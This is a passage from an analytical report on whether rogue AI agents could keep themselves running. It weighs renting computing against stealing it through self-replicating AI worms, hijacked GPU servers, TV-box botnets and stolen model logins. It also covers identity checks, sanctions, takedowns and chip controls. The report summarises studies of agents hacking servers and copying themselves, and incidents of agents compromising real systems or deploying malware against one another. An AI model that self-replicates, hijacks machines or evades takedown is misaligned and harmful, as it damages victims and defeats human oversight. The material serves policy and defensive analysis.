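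Later papers have made stronger claims. Hu and Long (2026), in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, cite Spore.fun as showing that agents already operate "with no human able to reach in and stop them". Hu also co-wrote the earlier study that reported the kill switch. *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, another of his papers, adds that an agent that runs out of money only freezes, and that anyone can revive it decades later by topping up its wallet. The blockchain might preserve the wallet, but the model and the agent's notes are stored on somebody's servers. If the host had deleted them, or the only chip with the keys had failed, adding money wouldn't revive the agent.

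### Newer agents that have to pay their way

*AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, September 2026) describes more than a dozen emails that agents from a company called iLands sent to the news site Futurism over six weeks. Many offered to write articles for money, and one scheme offered a chance to "name any street on Earth". An agent called Yun had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 outside the platform, and its service listing had received no orders in 26 days.

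Yun wrote that every action drained its internal token budget, so it had to find work to survive. But iLands runs the platform, and presumably sets the budget and could refill it. A threat of shutdown in such an email is evidence of a company's rules or sales technique, not of an agent that has to support itself.

Automaton, a 2026 project associated with the developer Sigil Wen, is another attempt to build agents that pay for their own computing. A full wallet wouldn't show that one of these agents supports itself, because the money could come from its developer or from token buyers. Whether such an agent is beyond human control depends on who can update its software and who can close the account behind its server.

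### Why people build agents they can't control

For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people experienced in deploying such agents, for 60 to 90 minutes each. Most were developers or founders at blockchain companies, and earlier interviewees had recommended some of them. Hu and colleagues also analyzed ten recorded talks, eight of them from a 2025 summit on agents and Ethereum. The study is therefore good evidence of enthusiasts' motives, but weaker evidence of how well their agents work.

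The main motive was distrust of people. One interviewee said that investors trust an agent with its own keys because no human can suddenly sell off the tokens it holds. Another argued that people who deposit money with an agent need proof that nobody has hijacked it, which a TEE can supply. Others liked that an agent could carry out a group's decisions while the members come and go, and one said that nobody has to wake up at 3 a.m. to sign a transaction.

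These motives give more reason to expect that somebody will deliberately give up control. The interviews add a commercial reason to those discussed earlier, since a developer who can't interfere with an agent may find it easier to attract other people's money. A person who means no harm could therefore create an agent that nobody can correct.

Hu and colleagues call the result a governance dilemma. Sealed hardware can guarantee that software runs as written, but a language model makes mistakes and can be misled by false information. If the agent has no kill switch, nobody can stop it when it goes wrong. If it has one, users have to trust whoever holds the switch, which the developers wanted to avoid.

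The interviewees suggested compromises, such as human "counselors" who can veto risky actions or a group that can jointly freeze an agent. These could work for a developer who wants a trustworthy product, but someone who wants an agent to be unstoppable would leave them out. Even a working kill switch may not be enough. One interviewee said it is very hard to prove that an agent has shut down and won't start up again elsewhere.

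Hu and colleagues doubt that ordinary law can govern these agents, partly because the agents operate across borders and courts can't hold software liable. They propose building rules into the infrastructure instead, such as a "Know Your Agent" registry that tracks each agent's reputation. A rogue agent would have little reason to register unless hosts or sellers refused to serve unregistered agents. Courts can still hold some of the people behind these agents responsible. One interviewee's team hadn't launched the token connected with its agent, but considered itself legally responsible because it controlled whether the agent stayed online.

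### Autonomous only in name

The interviews also contain evidence that these agents can be stopped. One developer said that most of them collapse when somebody cuts off their data feeds or access to outside services. Another pointed out that the models don't run on a blockchain and that the agents mostly interact with people on centralized platforms.

Grigor and colleagues call today's agents "autonomous only in name". Of the seven agent-building platforms they reviewed, four left the operator in control of execution and three offered at most partial protection. One of those three was ElizaOS, the toolkit behind Spore.fun. ElizaOS usually requires users to trust the host, although some developers have experimented with running it in trusted execution environments (TEEs).

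On an ordinary server, the host can replace the agent's model, alter what it reads, or invent or suppress its replies. Grigor and colleagues cite cases in which developers posed as their own agents for financial gain. These cases are a reason to be careful with claims that an agent acted by itself, since a person may have written its posts or approved its payments.

Their remedy, called VET, attaches evidence to each of the agent's outputs. A public document lists the model and tools the agent is supposed to use and explains how to verify each one. When an outside company runs the model, a third party called a notary helps prove that a reply came from that company's server, without seeing the contents. In a test with a trading agent, each decision took 5.8 seconds with this method and 4.2 seconds with a TEE that relayed the messages. That delay hardly matters for an agent that trades occasionally.

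VET makes forgery detectable if the notary is honest and the outside company's service works correctly. The host can still delay the agent, hide unwelcome results or switch it off. Grigor and colleagues describe full independence from the host as a goal they haven't reached.

*VET Your Agent* and *Trustless Autonomy* disagree less than their conclusions suggest. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu and colleagues) mainly describes what an agent could be like if every important part ran on sealed, decentralized hardware. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor and colleagues) describes how people deploy agents now, and most deployments run at least one of those parts outside such hardware.

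A rogue agent needs such proofs less than a trading agent does, because it may have no investors to reassure. A TEE would help it mainly by preventing the host from stealing its money or reading its plans. The host could still get rid of the agent without doing either.

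## Stolen computing as the alternative to buying it

The small agent in the earlier budget spent $26 a day, $24 of it on renting a graphics card. An agent that took over somebody else's machine would pay no rent, so it could do without earning money, which is the hardest requirement for honest agents to meet. If agents can reliably take over machines, it hardly matters whether anonymous sellers of computing exist.

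Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have run on their victims' computers for decades. An ordinary worm is small enough to run on almost any computer, but an AI agent also needs a model. It has to find a machine with enough memory for the weights, split the model across several machines, or steal access to a model that runs elsewhere.

### Breaking into GPU servers

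An agent can copy a model more easily if it doesn't have to break into a machine first. In 2025, researchers at Fudan University tested 32 AI systems that already had access to the machine, and 11 of them made a working copy of themselves.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, added hacking to the task in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. It told agents to break into a target server and install a working model and the harness there. A run succeeded if the installed model answered requests.

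| Model in charge | Model it copied | Successful runs, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5, 122 billion | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5, 122 billion | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |

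The 81% is the share of runs in which Opus 4.6 installed Qwen's weights, not its own, which it cannot access. The Qwen model it installed managed the same task in only 19% of runs. The last row matters more for an outside agent, because the model in that row is small enough to run on one gaming graphics card.

In one run, Palisade also started the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on a rented server in Canada with a single prompt. The model broke into a server in the United States and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland reached a fourth machine, in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. If every copy kept up that pace without failing, one would become a thousand in nine hours. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a public simulator that Palisade built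 to extrapolate the spread.

The extrapolation assumes that real machines are as easy to break into as Palisade's test machines. Palisade built each target with a single simple flaw and no defenses such as intrusion detection, stored the login details where real web applications rarely keep them, and gave the agent the target's address. Palisade thinks the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would probably be finding GPU servers that an agent can both reach and break into.

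### A worm that shares its victims' GPUs

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes a worm that reduces the need for GPU servers. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the company ServiceNow built it around an open-weight model that fits on one GPU. When the worm takes over a machine with a GPU, it installs a copy of the model there. On weaker machines it installs only the harness, which sends its requests to an infected GPU machine, so the worm can also spread to devices that can't run a model.

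Guan and colleagues released it 15 times, for a week each time and without human help, on an isolated network of 33 machines that included Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. On average, it gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. Spreading from one machine to about 20 more in a week means doubling roughly every day and a half, which is far slower than Palisade's chain.

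The newsletter Import AI (2026) puts the success rate of a full attack at about 37%. A worm that can retry does better, because three independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once 75% of the time. In the tests, the worm also exploited three flaws that had become public after the model's training ended, by reading the published warnings.

According to Guan and colleagues, each new infection costs the attacker nothing, and AI companies' safety controls are irrelevant because the worm uses no company's model. Both claims are fair as far as money and model developers go, but every attempt uses GPU time and gives somebody a chance to notice. The worm also depends on infected machines with GPUs to run its model. If only three have them, cleaning those three would leave the rest of the worm without a model until it captures another GPU.

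The researchers put common, real-world flaws on every machine, so the 62% applies to a badly maintained network. However, they deliberately left out anything that would have helped the worm hide.

### Television boxes

Few people monitor their cheap TV boxes as closely as companies monitor their GPU servers. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman reported experiments at Anthropic on whether an AI worm could run on such devices, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They expect such a worm to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days, but to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point.

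They bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes with 4 GB of memory each, for about $55 apiece, and split a model with 26 billion parameters across them. The group produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a step of 500 tokens takes 21 minutes and a task of 100 steps takes a day and a half. Matching the 74 tokens a second of the rented gaming card in the earlier example would take about 190 such groups, or 2,850 boxes.

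The Kimwolf botnet had over two million machines at its peak, many of them TV boxes. *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, relays an estimate that this many devices could run 133,000 copies of the model and produce 80,000 tokens a second, about as much as 40 Nvidia H100 GPUs. (At the measured 0.39 tokens a second per copy, they would produce only 52,000.) Palisade gives a price of $5 to $8 an hour for two H100s, so renting 40 would cost $2,400 to $3,840 a day, which a criminal group could afford. Hijacking two million devices to save that much rent makes sense only if the agent can't rent the GPUs or expects to lose them.

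A single small device can run a model faster, but only a much weaker one. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) ran a one-billion-parameter model on a 4 GB home computer at about 13 tokens a second. The model was told to control three listed devices and refuse all others, but it also tried to switch on a garage light that didn't exist.

Zhou and Freeman set up the TV boxes themselves. To test whether a model could do this, they had a nine-billion-parameter model install a similar-sized model on unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on eight of nine types. Notes from earlier attempts helped a lot, with success rising from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones that inherited them (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). This supports the earlier point that copies with identical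 weights can still improve across generations. According to 华尔街见闻, help from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, made no difference because the small model didn't know what to ask.

In the test closest to full replication, a worm had to spread through eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large Chinese model, was the only open-weight model tested that completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth.

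However, the researchers had removed the login from the devices, so the worm didn't have to break in, and they call the result an upper bound on real-world success. GLM-5.2 installed a model with eight billion parameters on the imitation devices, which were too small to run GLM-5.2 itself. It ran on a separate server throughout, and switching off that server would have stopped the spread.

Zhou and Freeman expect a model of 30 billion parameters or fewer to match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate, though they call the date a rough estimate. Saxton quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

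### What the critics say

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, said the Anthropic study showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). He is right about the first two, since the model that did the copying never copied itself and the devices had no security to break. His point about agency is weaker, because a person who deliberately releases a worm can supply the goal. The same page quotes a milder view from Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, who took the study as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

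The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly, commenting on Palisade's study in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, pointed out that malware has copied itself for decades. Malware that carries its own language model would be new, and O'Reilly knew of no case outside a laboratory. He also noted that the researchers had planted the flaws the agents found. This is a good reason not to read 81%, or even 33%, as the chance of breaking into an ordinary company.

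Other sceptics in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* expect network traffic to reveal an AI worm. The files in Palisade's larger test totalled about 119 GB, which takes 2 hours and 39 minutes to send at 100 Mbit/s. But the 27-billion-parameter model is 13.5 GB and takes only 18 minutes. Palisade adds that companies with GPUs routinely move large models, and that its agents didn't always transfer the files in the same way.

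### How quickly owners have to notice

Palisade cites a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion. If the chance of detection is the same every day, that works out at about 7% a day, slightly higher than the 5% takedown rate in the earlier examples. A population of thieves grows only if

**suitable targets found per copy per day × chance of success > λ_takedown**

With the 33% success rate from Palisade's test, each copy has to find a suitable target about every five days to keep the population steady. If each copy finds one a day, the population grows by 26% a day and doubles in less than three days. If each finds one a week, the population halves in a month. On better-defended machines, where perhaps 5% of attacks succeed, each copy would need to find 1.4 suitable targets a day for the population to hold steady.

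How fast a population of copies would grow therefore depends much less on the hour that a copy takes in the laboratory than on the supply of vulnerable machines. That supply shrinks as the worm spreads, because owners who discover the break-in usually fix the flaw as well as removing the worm. Ten days may also be an overestimate of how long an agent could keep a stolen machine. An intruder who only reads files can go unnoticed, but an agent that runs on a stolen GPU keeps it busy, and the owner may notice when trying to use it.

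### What agents stole in 2026

An agent can also steal a login to someone's account with a model company. It can then use a leading model without having to find hardware.

In the attack on the search company Perplexity described earlier, which began in late October 2026, the attacker was after credentials for Amazon Bedrock, through which companies rent access to leading models. According to ThreatRoundup's *One Prompt, 276 Tasks* (2026), the agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes at its busiest. Perplexity says it blocked everything.

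The attacker had left its own server exposed, and the contents showed that it had already broken into two other companies. *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the agent stole secrets from both. But according to ThreatRoundup, it never obtained the Bedrock access it sought.

*Autonomous AI Agent Spent Two Weeks Attacking Perplexity to Steal Cloud Credentials* (Faisal, 2026) explains that a human operator set the goal of this attack and the agent, which ran on the open-source security testing tool Cairn, worked out the steps. The case shows that somebody already wants agents to steal model access, but not that an agent has done so to keep itself running.

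Several other break-ins in 2026 happened during tests, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July. That month Anthropic disclosed that its models had also got into real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner had left them connected. The models treated real companies' systems as part of the exercise. In both cases people had set the task, and the agents did not rely on the machines they entered for inference. ROME's apparent mining used GPUs belonging to the people training it.

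There is some evidence that agents will use such methods without being asked. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an experiment in which Anthropic assigned three copies of a Claude model to translate a shared program into another programming language. Their goals conflicted, and the agents deployed self-replicating malware against one another. However, they were fighting over the program rather than trying to obtain computing to run on.

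### Theft and purchase compared

| | Renting a GPU | Hijacking a GPU server | Hijacking small devices | Stealing model access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost to the agent** | About $24 a day | No rent | No rent | None, because the victim gets the bill |
| **Time to get started** | Minutes, if an owner accepts | About an hour on an easy target, plus the search | Days for each doubling, by Anthropic's estimate | Immediate with a working login |
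| **Largest practical model** | Usually one that fits on a single card | Whatever the victim's server can hold | About 26 billion parameters, very slowly | The leading closed models |
| **What gives it away** | Little, since it looks like any other customer | A large transfer and a busy GPU | Gigabytes of unusual traffic | Usage that the victim didn't order |
| **Who wants it gone** | Few people, until someone complains | The owner and the police | Internet providers and security companies, more than the owners | The victim and the model company |

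Stealing computing is cheaper than buying it. It may also be the only way for an anonymous agent to run a very large model, since hardly anyone will rent it a machine with eight suitable GPUs, while many companies own such machines. But these machines are expensive, so the companies are likely to guard them well.

Renting computing is more dependable than stealing it. A host that is paid every hour has no reason to look for problems, and the agent knows when its deposit will run out. An agent on a stolen machine can lose it at any moment, along with any notes and wallet keys stored there. It therefore needs more backups than an agent that rents, and each backup requires another break-in, which adds another victim who might call the police.

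Stolen model access is the least secure kind of stolen computing for an agent, because it makes the agent depend again on a model company, which can cancel the login in seconds. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, so an agent that wrote five million tokens a day would add $200 a day to the victim's bill. A large company might overlook that for a month, but a small one probably wouldn't.

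### Agents that do both

An agent could combine stolen and rented computing. It could rent a cheap server for its notes and keys, where nobody is looking for it, and run its model on stolen GPUs. If it lost the GPUs, it would still have its memory and its money. It could instead rent one GPU to supply the model for many hijacked devices, the role that GPU machines played in the Toronto worm. An agent could also steal money first and use it to rent machines later. Agents that rob smart contracts would be well placed to do this.

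Using both stolen and rented computing makes an agent more robust against any single loss, but it also gives investigators more evidence. A victim's logs may contain the address of the rented server, and the server's host has a record of the payments. An agent that used only one method would leave either no victim to start an investigation or no payments to trace.

### Whether closing the market would push agents toward theft

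If every seller of computing checked its customers' identities, some agents that would have rented computing would presumably steal it instead. The Palisade, Toronto and Anthropic studies didn't let agents choose between renting and stealing, so they can't show how many would switch.

The number depends on who releases the agents as well as what they can do. A criminal who releases an agent to make money has no objection to stolen servers. The enthusiasts whom Hu and colleagues interviewed want an agent that can hold other people's money, and few investors would trust one that runs on hacked machines. Some models also refuse to take part. The larger Qwen model did so in 77 of its 124 runs on Palisade's first target, though anybody with the weights can train the refusals away.

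Suppose 100 agents are renting GPUs and 30 of them could steal enough computing to survive. If the market closes, the other 70 stop. If the 30 last half as long before they have to be replaced, because their victims are looking for them, about 15 are running at any time. That is a large reduction, but each of the 15 now does damage just by running, because it uses stolen machines. If better models raise the number of agents that could survive by stealing from 30 to 90, closing the market leaves 45 running on stolen machines.

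The objection that markets don't matter is therefore overstated for the agents of 2026. The small open-weight models that an outsider can run cheaply have broken into machines that researchers made easy to enter, but renting a GPU is still much easier for them than breaking into a defended one. The objection will get stronger if such models learn to find and enter ordinary servers, unless the same models help owners fix the flaws in those servers first.

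## Identity checks, shutdowns and other controls on computing

Governments could close the market for anonymous computing only by requiring identity checks at nearly every company and marketplace that rents out machines, and few have done so. Most other controls apply only after an agent has started running, and they depend on somebody noticing it.

### Identity checks for cloud customers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring companies that rent out computing to check who their foreign customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) covers "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented computing on which customers run software of their choice, including cheap virtual servers, whole machines and free trials. Providers would record every customer's name, address, email, phone number and source of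 payment, and the internet addresses from which the customer manages the account. They would also verify the identity of foreign customers, and of any foreigner who controls a customer company or owns at least 25% of it. Each provider could choose its own methods but would need a written procedure for refusing or closing accounts it couldn't verify.

A rogue agent has no identity of its own, so it would need to use an account that a person had opened or pass as a person, which models did badly in 2025. But the proposal would exempt many sellers and customers. Providers wouldn't have to verify American customers' identities, and the Bureau of Industry and Security asked whether the data would be enough to tell Americans from foreigners. Foreign subsidiaries of American providers would also be exempt. Foreign companies that resell American computing would have to check their customers, but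 foreign hosts that use their own machines would not.

Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected final rules by the end of that year. None followed, and the AGORA database of AI policies lists the rule as neither enacted nor finalized in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The proposed requirement that providers report foreign customers who trained large AI models lost its legal basis in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order by President Biden that supported it. The administration could still complete the part on identity checks, because it rests on an order from Trump's first term and on a national emergency over cyberattacks. Trump has extended that emergency to April 2027, according to PRIA's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026).

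Some critics think identity checks would achieve little. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy institute ITIF, argues that the checks would divert effort from finding actual attacks, and doubts that they would have stopped Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that used valid accounts. This is a good objection where agents steal logins, because the account's owner has already passed the check. It is weaker where an agent wants to rent a machine itself, without an intelligence service's help.

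Since December 2022, a Chinese law against telecom and online fraud has required companies that offer cloud services or server hosting in China to obtain customers' real identities and to refuse anyone who withholds them. India has required data centers and cloud companies to keep customers' validated names and addresses since 2022. EU law requires domain-name registrars to verify their customers' contact details, but neither the EU nor the UK appears to have a general duty to verify people who rent servers.

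### Thresholds built for large customers

Many proposals for cloud oversight target companies that train leading models. In an early example, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government ensure that providers identify their customers as banks do, partly to get warning of sudden advances in AI and partly to close loopholes in export controls. They later pointed out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* that providers already measure each customer's use for billing and can cut off access at any time. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues argue that providers should have legal obligations connected with the AI that customers develop and deploy on their machines.

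A computing threshold that works for training is far too high for a running agent. Biden's order set its reporting threshold for most models at 10²⁶ calculations in training. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so a server with eight of them, running at full speed, would take 12.5 billion seconds, or about 400 years, to reach it. The small agent from the earlier budget would take about 800,000 years, because its 27-billion-parameter model does roughly two calculations per parameter for each token and runs at 74 tokens a second.

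The newest American rule is based on the size of the rented hardware instead. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since November 19, 2026, a company has needed a license to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to certain foreign customers. These customers are companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000, in one data center or several linked ones. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100, that is about 989 × 16, or 15,800.

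| What the agent rents | Approximate TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One RTX 4090 | 5,300 | 0.04% |
| One server with eight H100s | 126,000 | 1% |
| Nine such servers, enough for ten trillion parameters at 4 bits | 1,140,000 | 9.5% |
| About 760 H100s | 12,000,000 | 100% |

An agent with no company behind it has no headquarters, so the rule wouldn't apply to it even if it rented all 760. But a data center has to identify its customers to know which ones the rule covers, so the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tells data centers to investigate their customers, including indirect owners. This may already be affecting small customers. EconoTimes' *Bitdeer AI Cloud Restricts Access Under U.S. Export Rules* (2026) reports that the GPU cloud Bitdeer blocked internet addresses from the listed countries and strengthened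 identity reviews for all its customers. An export rule aimed at Chinese companies may therefore hinder rogue agents more than its threshold suggests, but only at sellers that worry about export law.

Before this rule, it seemed that no US export control would restrict cloud rental once the government withdrew Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, as National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* observed in 2025. Enforcement has also been patchy. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* describes how Shenzhen University used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through AWS. This came to light only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents, which an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet would not publish.

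### What providers can notice

A provider's terms of service normally let it close an abusive account, so this requires no new law. To find such accounts, the provider can look for many sign-ups that share a payment source, and later for attacks on other machines, traffic to mining networks or complaints from victims. Alibaba's firewall detected ROME's apparent mining in this way.

Automated sign-ups were a problem before AI agents could make them. In January 2023 Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a group that had opened more than 130,000 accounts on cloud and developer platforms to mine cryptocurrency with computing that was free or that it didn't pay for. At its busiest, the group created three to five GitHub accounts a minute, evidently without being stopped by CAPTCHAs.

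These signals work best against agents that attack somebody or try to get computing for free. An agent that pays for one GPU and writes product descriptions looks like thousands of other customers, and most hosts avoid reading what customers run because of privacy and cost. A company that sells a model's output handles every prompt, so it can see much more of what its customers are doing.

False alarms limit how aggressively a provider can search for rogue agents. Suppose a cloud company has a million customers, 100 of which are rogue agents, and a detector that catches 90% of the agents but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The detector would flag 90 agents and about 10,000 other customers. If the company closed all these accounts, more than 99% of the closures would be mistakes. If employees spent 15 minutes reviewing each account first, the work would take about 2,500 hours. Combining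 several signals would help. Sharing information between companies would also help, since copies of one agent may look ordinary at each host and suspicious only when viewed together.

### Hosts that ignore complaints

Some companies, which investigators call bulletproof hosts, sell protection from these controls by renting servers to criminals and ignoring complaints from victims and police. Governments began to use financial sanctions against these hosts more often in 2025.

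In February, the US, the UK and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host that had served the ransomware group LockBit, and Dutch police took 127 of its servers offline in Amsterdam. The US sanctioned another Russian host, Aeza Group, on July 1. In November, the three countries jointly sanctioned a third, Media Land.

Sanctions make it illegal for people and companies in the sanctioning country to do business with the host. This gives network operators, data centers and payment companies a strong reason to drop the host, even if it is beyond that country's legal reach. But the host can move its operations to another company. The security company Silent Push saw blocks of Aeza's internet addresses shift to a British company, Hypercore, within three weeks of the July sanctions. The US Treasury added Hypercore to its sanctions list in November, so the relocated business had about four months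 before it was sanctioned too.

Seizing the hardware is more abrupt. In November 2025, Dutch police took about 250 physical servers from another bulletproof host, which also shut down the thousands of virtual servers running on them. The police could do this because the machines were in the Netherlands.

A bulletproof host would be most useful to a rogue agent for running its harness and storing its notes and keys, because such hosts mainly sell ordinary servers. It would also be risky, because investigators already watch these hosts and the owners are criminals who could read the agent's wallet keys. An agent that attracts no complaints is probably safer with a respectable host, which sanctions don't target.

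### Cutting off the network

A data center or internet carrier can disconnect a hosting company along with all its customers. In November 2008, two carriers stopped serving McColo, a Californian hosting company that housed the control servers of several large botnets, after a journalist showed them evidence of abuse. Spam worldwide fell by roughly two-thirds almost overnight, then returned to its earlier level over about four months as the spammers found other hosts.

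The carriers could act quickly because they relied on their own contracts and didn't need a court order. Cutting off a host does much more collateral damage when most of its customers are honest. Wu recounts that an AWS outage in October 2025 took down the trading platforms Coinbase and Robinhood within minutes, while the blockchains kept running. Nobody would cut off a provider of that size to stop one agent, so large hosts have to find the individual account. If an agent runs on a home computer, the household's internet provider could disconnect it, but would usually want a legal order or evidence of an attack first.

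In 2025, Michael Vermeer of the research organization RAND examined far more drastic responses to an AI that had spread around the world and couldn't be removed by ordinary means. Governments could set off nuclear weapons at high altitude to destroy electronics, shut down the global internet, or release other AI systems to hunt the rogue one or crowd it out of its machines. None of these options looked dependable. The first two would do enormous damage themselves, and the third could create another system that people can't control. These measures would be far out of proportion to the agents of 2026, and Vermeer's analysis is mainly a reason to act while a population of rogue agents is small.

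### A takedown rate from a real botnet

The examples in earlier sections assumed that a copy has a 5% daily chance of being shut down. Microsoft's operation against TrickBot gives some idea of what a determined effort can achieve. TrickBot was a botnet of over a million infected computers, which criminals used to steal bank logins and deliver ransomware.

In October 2020 Microsoft obtained an American court order, partly by arguing that the criminals were infringing its copyright, and worked with telecom companies in several countries to disable TrickBot's control servers. Over about twelve days it identified 69 existing servers, and 59 more that the operators tried to add. It disabled 120 of the 128. If each server had the same chance of surviving each day, then

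**daily takedown rate = 1 − (8 ÷ 128)^(1/12) ≈ 21%**

The true rate was somewhat higher, because the newer servers had been online for less than twelve days. Microsoft removed about ten servers a day while the criminals added about five. A lineage of AI agents facing the same response would shrink quickly unless each copy could start more than one new copy every five days.

But Microsoft couldn't keep up the effort indefinitely, and the operators rebuilt. In November 2021, machines infected with TrickBot helped bring back Emotet, another botnet, which police from eight countries had taken down that January. TrickBot's operators shut it down themselves in February 2022, about 16 months after Microsoft's operation.

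An intense campaign therefore only delays the growth of a large population. If it leaves 8 copies out of 128 and the survivors then grow by 5% a day, the population is back to 128 in about two months. At the earlier rates of 10% for new copies and 5% for shutdowns, eight survivors have only a 0.4% chance of dying out through random variation. The same campaign against 16 copies would leave about one, and a single survivor has a 50% chance of dying out.

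Rogue agents could be harder to find than TrickBot's servers. Computers infected with TrickBot had to contact its control servers, so investigators could read the servers' addresses from the malware. Independent agents don't need to contact each other. TrickBot also had many victims, which gave Microsoft a reason to spend money and a court a reason to help, but it isn't obvious who would bring a case against an agent that pays for its servers and harms nobody.

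### Chips and model downloads

Governments could also act on the hardware itself. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, proposed that exported AI chips be able to report where they are. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a built-in key, and the server times the reply:

**maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2**

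Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after a server sends it a request, the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of that server. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built location software that customers could choose to install.

A location check can expose a smuggled chip, but it doesn't reveal who is renting the chip or what it is computing. An H100 that an agent rents from a legitimate data center would pass. Location checks might help indirectly by reducing the supply of chips held by sellers who are already breaking the law. Making chips stop working without a regularly renewed license would be a much stronger control, but it would also give governments and hackers a way to disable honest customers' machines. Nvidia publicly opposes building in kill switches. Chip makers could also refuse to vouch for a suspect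 machine through their attestation services, but this would affect only agents that depend on sealed hardware.

Download sites can remove a model within minutes, under their own rules or after a legal demand. Removal does little once people have the files. In 2023, Meta shared its first Llama model only with approved researchers, but somebody leaked the weights about a week after the announcement. Copies kept circulating even after Meta sent takedown requests. A running agent also has its own copy of the weights, which it could pass on.

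Removing a model's published weights could slow people who want to release new agents, especially in the first hours after the weights appear. The developer has far more influence before publication, when it can test whether the model copies itself or breaks into servers and decide not to release it.

### Whether purchases can be restricted

People who have debated autonomous replication disagree about how hard it would be to keep agents from buying computing. One side thinks that crime is hard to prevent but that payment for computing is relatively easy to stop. They also argue that a large population of agents would be easier to find, because more copies leave more traces, and that if countries could agree to slow down AI development as a whole, they could presumably agree to restrict rogue agents too.

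Others doubt that anyone could tightly control the rental of eight-GPU servers. One participant in the discussion had rented three the week before without an identity check. Graphics processors are spread around the world, often nobody tracks who owns them, and some countries might set looser rules to attract business. If the agents worked in dozens of separate groups with different security habits, police might find them as hard to eliminate as hacker networks or insurgencies.

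The two sides are partly answering different questions. Those who doubt that a lockdown would work accept that the world could keep agents away from most GPUs, and that this would get easier as manufacturers vet buyers of new chips more carefully, but they deny that it could keep agents away from every GPU. The single rental without an identity check is evidence for their view, although it doesn't establish how many other sellers would skip the check or how long such a customer could keep renting.

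Identity checks would be much easier to enforce for large machines than for small ones. A server with eight H100s costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and relatively few companies rent them out, so governments could plausibly make most of those companies check their customers. A gaming card costs a couple of thousand dollars and millions of people own one, so a rule that covered every possible seller would have to apply to individuals renting out cards from their homes. Restrictions on purchases would therefore limit the size of the model an agent can run more than they would stop it from running one at all. That is a serious handicap at present, because agents using models that fit on one card struggle to earn enough to cover the rent, but it will matter less as small models improve.

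### Costs for everyone else

To catch an agent on a single card, a provider has to check every customer, including students, small firms, and dissidents and others with good reasons to stay anonymous, and store what it collects. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had reached a contractor's systems and might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. The American proposal would avoid part of the risk of such a breach, because it doesn't require national identification numbers and lets providers verify customers without documents.

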